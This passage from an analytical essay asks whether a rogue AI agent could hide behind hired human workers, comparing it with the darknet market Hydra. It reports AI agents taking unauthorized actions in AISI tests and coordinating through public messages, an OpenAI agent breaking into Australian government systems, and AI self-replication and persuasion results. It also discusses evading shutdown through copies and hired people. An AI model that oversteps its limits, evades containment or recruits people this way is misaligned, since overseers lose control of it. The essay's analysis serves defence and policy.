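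Mythos 5 was used in 43 runs and must account for nine of the ten runs with unauthorized actions, or about one in five of its runs. That rate would not apply elsewhere, because the runs influenced one another and most of the 19 actions belong to one long effort by a single agent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using the accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is outside a test.

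Most of what the public knows comes from AISI, which declined interview requests from Scientific American. It says it plans an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. AISI had reasons both to disclose the incident and to present it carefully, since its own decisions about internet access and monitoring helped cause it. Still, AISI is unlikely to have invented the story, because it makes the institute look bad.

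### How persuasive the models are

Experiments suggest that AI agents can be good at persuading people, despite the maintainer's refusal. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from the institute and the University of Oxford published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The AI systems they tested were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money, so the effect was not limited to what participants said they believed.

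The earlier paper *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) helps explain where this ability comes from. In experiments with almost 77,000 participants, 19 models argued about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and telling it how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Adapting the argument to the individual had a much smaller effect. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

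A maintainer is hard to persuade this way because they can read the code and check whether the change does what the agent claims. Someone deciding whether to donate can check much less. Someone offered a job by a stranger on Telegram is in between, because they can judge the pay and the task but usually not the purpose. Hydra's recruitment advertisements did well by exaggerating the pay and the task. None of the persuasion experiments asked anyone to take a legal or physical risk, so they cannot show how well an AI would recruit people for such work.

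### Copying itself without help

How much an AI agent would need people depends on what it can do alone. The institute tested part of this in RepliBench (2025), a set of 86 tasks covering what a model would need to do to copy itself to other computers: get money and computing power, obtain a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), install the copy, and keep it running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed more than half the time on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts, and on nine when researchers counted only the hardest version of each.

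Allowing ten attempts makes a large difference because small chances add up, as they do with repeated arrests of couriers. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only about 6.7% of them, or one in 15, has an even chance of at least one success in ten, so it could pass by this standard. Failed attempts in the test take up only time, but a real hosting company might close the account after the first few.

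The models did worst at passing the identity checks that some providers require and at setting up copies that would keep running reliably. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, put the success rate on its self-replication tests at about 5% for models from 2023 and 60% for the best models of 2025.

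The 60% score is for separate tasks, and an agent with a 60% chance at each of the four stages, and one try at each, would complete all four only 13% of the time. The real figure could be higher, because agents can retry some steps, or much lower, because the test environments were simplified and had no security staff looking for the copies. The institute warned that an attempt would be unlikely to succeed in the real world. But both sets of results are older than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so they probably understate how well the latest models would do on the same tests.

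## Could an AI agent shield itself with hired people?

Whether hired people could protect an AI agent depends on who is behind the agent and where it runs. Three situations are easy to confuse, partly because in each one a worker would see a message offering a job and a transfer paying for it.

### Three situations

In the first situation, a criminal uses an AI agent to manage workers. The core is the criminal, their money, and the account or computer the agent runs on. The agent replaces a shop operator, or whoever typed as Privet Bot. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a legal study of AI agents that hire people for crimes, treats this as the easy case for a court, because someone who plans a crime can be guilty even if other people carry it out. The criminal's prompts could also serve as evidence.

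A similar case has already occurred in hacking, though without hired people. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty organizations and had broken into a few of them. According to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* (2026), the hackers posed as a security firm and divided the attack into pieces that looked innocent. Hydra's shops similarly kept couriers ignorant of the whole operation, but in this case it was the AI that saw only part of the work. But every piece ran through Anthropic's systems, and the company detected the campaign.

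In the second situation, an agent runs on a company's servers and does something nobody asked for. The core is the company's own equipment and accounts. AISI's test runs in July 2026 were like this, and Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* describes another case. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be researching public healthcare spending broke into an Australian government site for Medicare statistics and got into three other government systems. Loris Degioanni, who founded the security firm Sysdig, told Live Science that an agent's autonomy "always begins with something a human hands it", such as a password or a tool.

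A company can stop such an agent once it knows what the agent is doing, but that can take a while. Australia's government complained that OpenAI took almost three months to tell it about the break-in. Hired people would do little to protect the agent in the meantime. The company already knows where its own servers are, so the agent would have to hide what it was doing, and each worker would be another outsider who might complain to the company.

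In the third situation, a rogue AI agent runs on computers it has obtained for itself, and no person is responsible for it any longer. Its core consists of the model's weights, the machines that run them and the money that pays for the machines. There is no confirmed example. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* that the scenario of an AI too capable for humans to control did not seem to have happened. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which looks at how outsiders might spot a loss of control from public information, also concludes that current agents cannot yet copy themselves fully autonomously with publicly available techniques. That conclusion relies on AISI's 2025 work, so it may already be out of date.

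During a real incident, investigators might not know which of the three situations they were in. RAND, an American research institute, held an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that identifying the attacker emerged as a key need. An arrested worker could not have helped much, because in all three situations the worker would have dealt with their boss only by text.

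### An employer nobody can arrest

Researchers worried about rogue agents before any website let agents hire people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication, a common reference, for the view that AI systems able to copy themselves could operate beyond human control and oversight. The paper defines autonomous replication as including making money, acquiring computing power, maintaining copies and adapting to obstacles "without human assistance". Replication that relies on hired people therefore falls outside the definition, but those people might supply abilities a model lacks. For example, AISI found that the models it tested were weakest at passing identity checks, which any adult with a passport can pass.

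*AI Finds A Way* (2026) warns that an AI confined to a sandbox could still gain a lot of influence if it can convince people to act for it. It also notes that, in the GPT-4 test with the TaskRabbit worker, researchers had supplied the account and suggested hiring someone. Krook goes further, arguing that agents no longer need robots to commit physical crimes because they can pay people. He compares the agent to the mastermind in a heist film, who may be the only one to know the whole plan.

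The cases of Hydra and the saboteurs' handlers suggest that an AI agent could shield itself with hired people. Tens of thousands of people worked for Hydra's shops without meeting the owners, and Dylan Earl arranged an arson attack for two Telegram accounts. Neither arrangement required the employer to be human. Couriers who had never seen or heard a shop's owner would have had no way to tell if an AI had replaced the owner.

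An AI agent might do some of the managing better than people do. It could talk to many workers at once. If it replaced the shop operators, there would be fewer people to bribe or arrest, and nobody to skim the bitcoin as the former Moscow operator did. *Signals in the Noise* adds that an agent's abilities, unlike a human adversary's, grow with the computing power it controls. An agent that earned more could therefore become more capable.

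*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence needs an adversary who weighs the costs and changes course, so sanctions, legal liability and even force might not work on an AI that could copy itself and secure its own computing power. Investigators also couldn't offer an AI agent a shorter prison sentence in a deal like the one Alexey Baykov made with prosecutors.

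Krook is mostly concerned with the people below and around the agent. English law has long held people guilty of crimes they commit through someone who doesn't know about them. In one old case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. She was innocent because she didn't know about the poison, and he was guilty of murder. The rule works only if there is a guilty person behind the innocent one. If an AI agent splits a crime into errands that are each legal, the workers may be as innocent as Saunders's wife, and the law cannot hold the agent guilty as it did Saunders.

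He goes through five scenarios and asks who would be criminally liable in each. Help Net Security counted twenty combinations of actor and scenario. Only one gives direct liability, for the user who deliberately gets around an AI's safeguards to commit a crime. Ten depend on what the person knew or intended, and nine give no liability. That last figure is less alarming than it sounds, because five of the nine may only reflect the fact that current law cannot convict an AI, which is one of the four actors in each scenario.

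The rule also protects fewer workers than it seems to. The men who burned the London warehouse didn't know who had ordered it, but they knew they were setting fire to a building, and the judge sent them to prison. Hydra's couriers knew they were hiding drugs. Krook says that a worker who suspects a crime and decides not to ask may be guilty too. An agent could find innocent workers only for errands that look harmless, like walking in circles outside Porto's city hall.

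Authorities can stop the agent even where nobody is guilty. German police closed Hydra without being able to name its administrators. They needed a judge's order and a hosting company, and neither would have required a human suspect at the top.

### Servers, accounts and payments

Hiding the employer's name does not hide the computers an operation runs on. Hydra's administrators stayed anonymous to nearly everyone, but they needed 55 servers. Daly and Shortis report that the size and depth of this infrastructure surprised the German police. Somebody had to rent and pay for the servers, which is why Dmitry Pavlov's company had invoices from a data centre.

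A rogue AI agent would depend on its machines more than Hydra did, because it cannot run without them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes between people who deliberately release self-copying agents and agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. In the second case, a rogue system at the level of the best models would have to steal or recreate its weights, and it might need specialized infrastructure and far more hardware to run. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole containment plan on this dependence, recommending that responders target the infrastructure the AI needs to operate.

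Hired people could help by lending an agent their names, but this would put them in Pavlov's position. The closer hired people get to the core of an operation, the less they resemble couriers. Couriers were replaceable because each one knew little and left after a few months, whereas a person whose name is on a hosting contract gets bills, regular payments and, eventually, a letter from the police.

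The best reply to this objection is that Hydra was one website with one main hub, whereas an AI can copy itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* claims that once an AI can replicate reliably, shutting down servers becomes ineffective. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the copies could be on many organizations' machines, and nobody would have the authority to shut them all down.

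This is partly a disagreement about what counts as success, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a rogue agent has 50 copies on different machines, and investigators have a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy survives is

$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 0.995$$

so investigators who wanted to find every copy would almost certainly fail. But on average only five copies would be left, with about a tenth of the computing power. If the survivors then doubled before the next search, their number would still shrink over time as long as each search found more than half of them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* accepts this kind of result, since it counts an AI that survives but can no longer operate freely as contained. Copies that shared a host or a payment account would also tend to be found together, which favours the investigators.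 The reply is therefore strong against anyone who promises to eradicate a rogue agent and much weaker against anyone who wants to stop it from running a large workforce.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes tracking shipments of AI chips through manufacturers and distributors, so that governments could find the chips and inspect them or shut them down. That might work for the largest models. It would help less against smaller models that run on common equipment, though these would presumably also be worse at hiring and managing people.

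Payments also leave a trail. An agent on an ordinary task site can hire people only after someone has given it card details or a log-in, as Krook notes, so in the first two situations the payment usually leads to a person or a company. A rogue agent would need its own money. It could use cryptocurrency, but its workers would need to be able to spend what they earn. Hydra's sellers faced this problem on a large scale. According to OCCRP's *Russian Dark Web Site Responsible for Massive Drug Deals*, the site made them take their profits in rubles, and Russia had few places to change cryptocurrency into cash. Investigators can also trace a payment back from any worker who hands over a phone.

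That also makes the agent's ability to manage many workers a weakness. One arrested worker might reveal very little, but, as with Mikhailov's workers, the small risks of exposure add up when everyone has the same employer.

Many separate agents might spread the risk, as Hydra's thousands of shops did. But each would need its own computing power and money, which would give hosts and exchanges more to notice.

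### Keeping workers, and paying for them

An AI agent would also have trouble disciplining the people it hired. Hydra's shops relied on deposits, copies of identity documents and hired enforcers, and couriers still stole from them. The agent Adi had no leverage over the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers when he stopped answering, so it sent more messages.

Supporters of the transfer argument can answer that shops needed these measures because couriers carried goods worth far more than their pay. Someone who photographs a building or delivers a letter carries nothing worth stealing. A task site can hold the fee until the work is done, and handlers have hired saboteurs without requiring a deposit. Shops also hired strangers to carry out their violence, so in principle any employer with money could do the same.

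The answers are convincing for small errands but weaker once a worker has charge of something valuable, such as hardware or money, which is where a rogue agent would need the most help. The handlers' record is also discouraging. Earl's group set their fire early, without approval, and then spent weeks trying to get paid.

Workers also have to trust the employer. Goonetilleke and colleagues mention that the administrators of several darknet markets have closed their sites and kept the money, and that customers have become very sensitive to signs of this. Workers would have similar reason to distrust a new, unknown employer whose promises no court would enforce, whether or not it was an AI.

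High turnover and costly delivery are more closely tied to Hydra's drug trade. Shops could afford both because buyers covered the cost. Delivering a package of amphetamine cost about $17, so the starting money of Anthropic's office shop would have paid for only 58 dead drops.

An AI agent would be well suited to recruiting. It could answer applicants at any hour, and RentAHuman had plenty of them. It could also steal money instead of earning it, since the July 2026 incidents show that some models can already break into real systems. But stolen money draws the attention of exchanges and police, and easy recruiting doesn't remove the risk from workers who leave with a phone full of messages and no reason to stay quiet.

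### Work that needs trusted people

Employers wanted to know more about workers who could cause larger losses, and shops did not give important jobs to strangers. Wholesalers and carriers had to put down large deposits, according to Daly and Shortis, and many wholesalers had first proved themselves as couriers. The people who ran Hydra had worked together for years.

The best reply to the objection is that many of those trusted jobs involved office work that an AI might do itself. Hydra's administrators had to trust Pavlov and Boris Gubko because they needed someone to maintain the servers. An agent that could write code, answer customers and keep accounts would need to hire people for fewer jobs, perhaps mostly simple physical ones.

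However, some physical jobs, such as installing or storing machines, still require trust. Skilled people are also better at noticing when something is wrong, as the open-source maintainer in AISI's test runs showed. So an agent would most easily deceive the workers who are least useful to it.

### How much Hydra owed to the Russian police

If Hydra survived because Russian police did not pursue it, its history is weak evidence of how an AI agent would fare elsewhere. Goonetilleke and colleagues report that members of the Russian parliament discussed the market at hearings in 2019, so the state almost certainly knew about it. Daly and Shortis write that arrests of senior traffickers had weakened RAMP by 2017, which suggests that arresting people above the couriers did hurt a market. Most Western darknet markets last less than a year, because police close them or the administrators run off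 with the money. German investigators shut Hydra down about eight months after opening a case on it.

A defender of the transfer argument could point out that the police might be just as unprepared for rogue agents. Nobody has had to catch one, and no force is obviously responsible for it. Good policing doesn't always have lasting effects either. In November 2014 an international operation cut the number of darknet markets from 19 to 12, and within six months trade on the remaining markets was higher than before.

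That recovery happened because the sellers were still free and still had drugs to sell. A rogue agent that lost its computers would have no independent businesses to carry on without it, only any copies of itself that investigators had missed. Hydra lasted seven years against unprepared police partly because its customers were content and its victims were mostly its own staff. An agent that breaks into companies or hires arsonists makes enemies that have security teams, and governments put far more effort into responding to the parcel fires than Russia put into fighting mephedrone.

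### Where others could step in

AI providers are in the best position to intervene in the first two situations, because the agent runs on their systems or through their accounts. They can look for a customer who splits a harmful job into harmless pieces, and suspend the account. They can do much less about a model that somebody runs privately. *Signals in the Noise* predicts that early attempts by an AI to gain power will leave obvious traces, but warns that a more capable agent might learn to leave fewer. It is therefore more useful to detect such attempts early.

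Hosts can check who their customers are and respond quickly when police or another company reports a problem. Exchanges can do the same for customers who move money through them, but they may not want to, since Hydra's users brought some exchanges a significant share of their revenue. Goonetilleke and colleagues suggest financial regulation as a way to limit markets like Hydra. Exchanges would have a reason to check if they could lose their licences for ignoring these customers.

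Task sites could do more, since they see each request before any worker does and often hold the money. They could start with simple filters like those Mehta and Deshkumar tried on RentAHuman's listings. They could also require a named person or company behind every agent that posts, and pass workers' complaints to that person or company.

Police can pool what they learn from different workers, as the European investigators did in the parcel case, and officers can apply for the jobs themselves. Goonetilleke and colleagues describe another idea from research on markets for stolen data, in which officers pose as sellers or leave bad reviews until nobody trusts the market. That could work on Telegram channels that recruit for crimes, but on an ordinary task site it would mostly hurt honest people.

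Krook proposes making developers liable for serious public harm, and making users of AI agents and the workers those agents hire strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. Under strict liability, prosecutors would not have to prove intent. Liability for users and developers would give them a reason to watch their agents. Strict liability for workers seems harder to justify, since it would fall on the people who know the least, as Russian drug law did with couriers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* is a better starting point, because it still attributes the actions of runaway copies to the organization that first deployed the agent. Investigators might be able to trace a rogue agent back to that organization even when nobody there can stop it.

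The last three rows of the table are inferences, since no rogue agent is known to have hired anyone.

| Arrangement | What is hidden | What is exposed | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra shop | The owner's name, from couriers and buyers | Couriers and their phones, stock, the shop's account and bitcoin | Police, by following stock and pooling arrests; the market's administrators; exchanges |
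| Hydra itself | The administrators' names and the location of the servers | Rented servers, bills, salaried staff, money leaving the site | Hosts; exchanges; police in the country where the servers are |
| Saboteurs' handlers | The handler's name and employer | Workers, the goods they carry, messages, repeated use of one handler | Police working across borders; exchanges; countries the handler travels through |
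| Criminal using an AI agent | The criminal's name, from the workers | Prompts, the account with the AI provider, payments, workers | AI providers; task sites; exchanges; police, who can arrest the criminal |
| Agent on a company's servers | What the agent is doing, until somebody notices | The servers, logs and accounts, all of which the company controls | The company or AI provider, by stopping the agent; task sites; anyone who receives its messages and reports them |
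| Rogue AI agent on computers it has obtained | The absence of any person behind it, and perhaps where its copies are | Computers, money, workers, anyone who has lent it a name | Hosts and owners of the computers; exchanges; task sites; police, who could seize machines but would have no employer to arrest |
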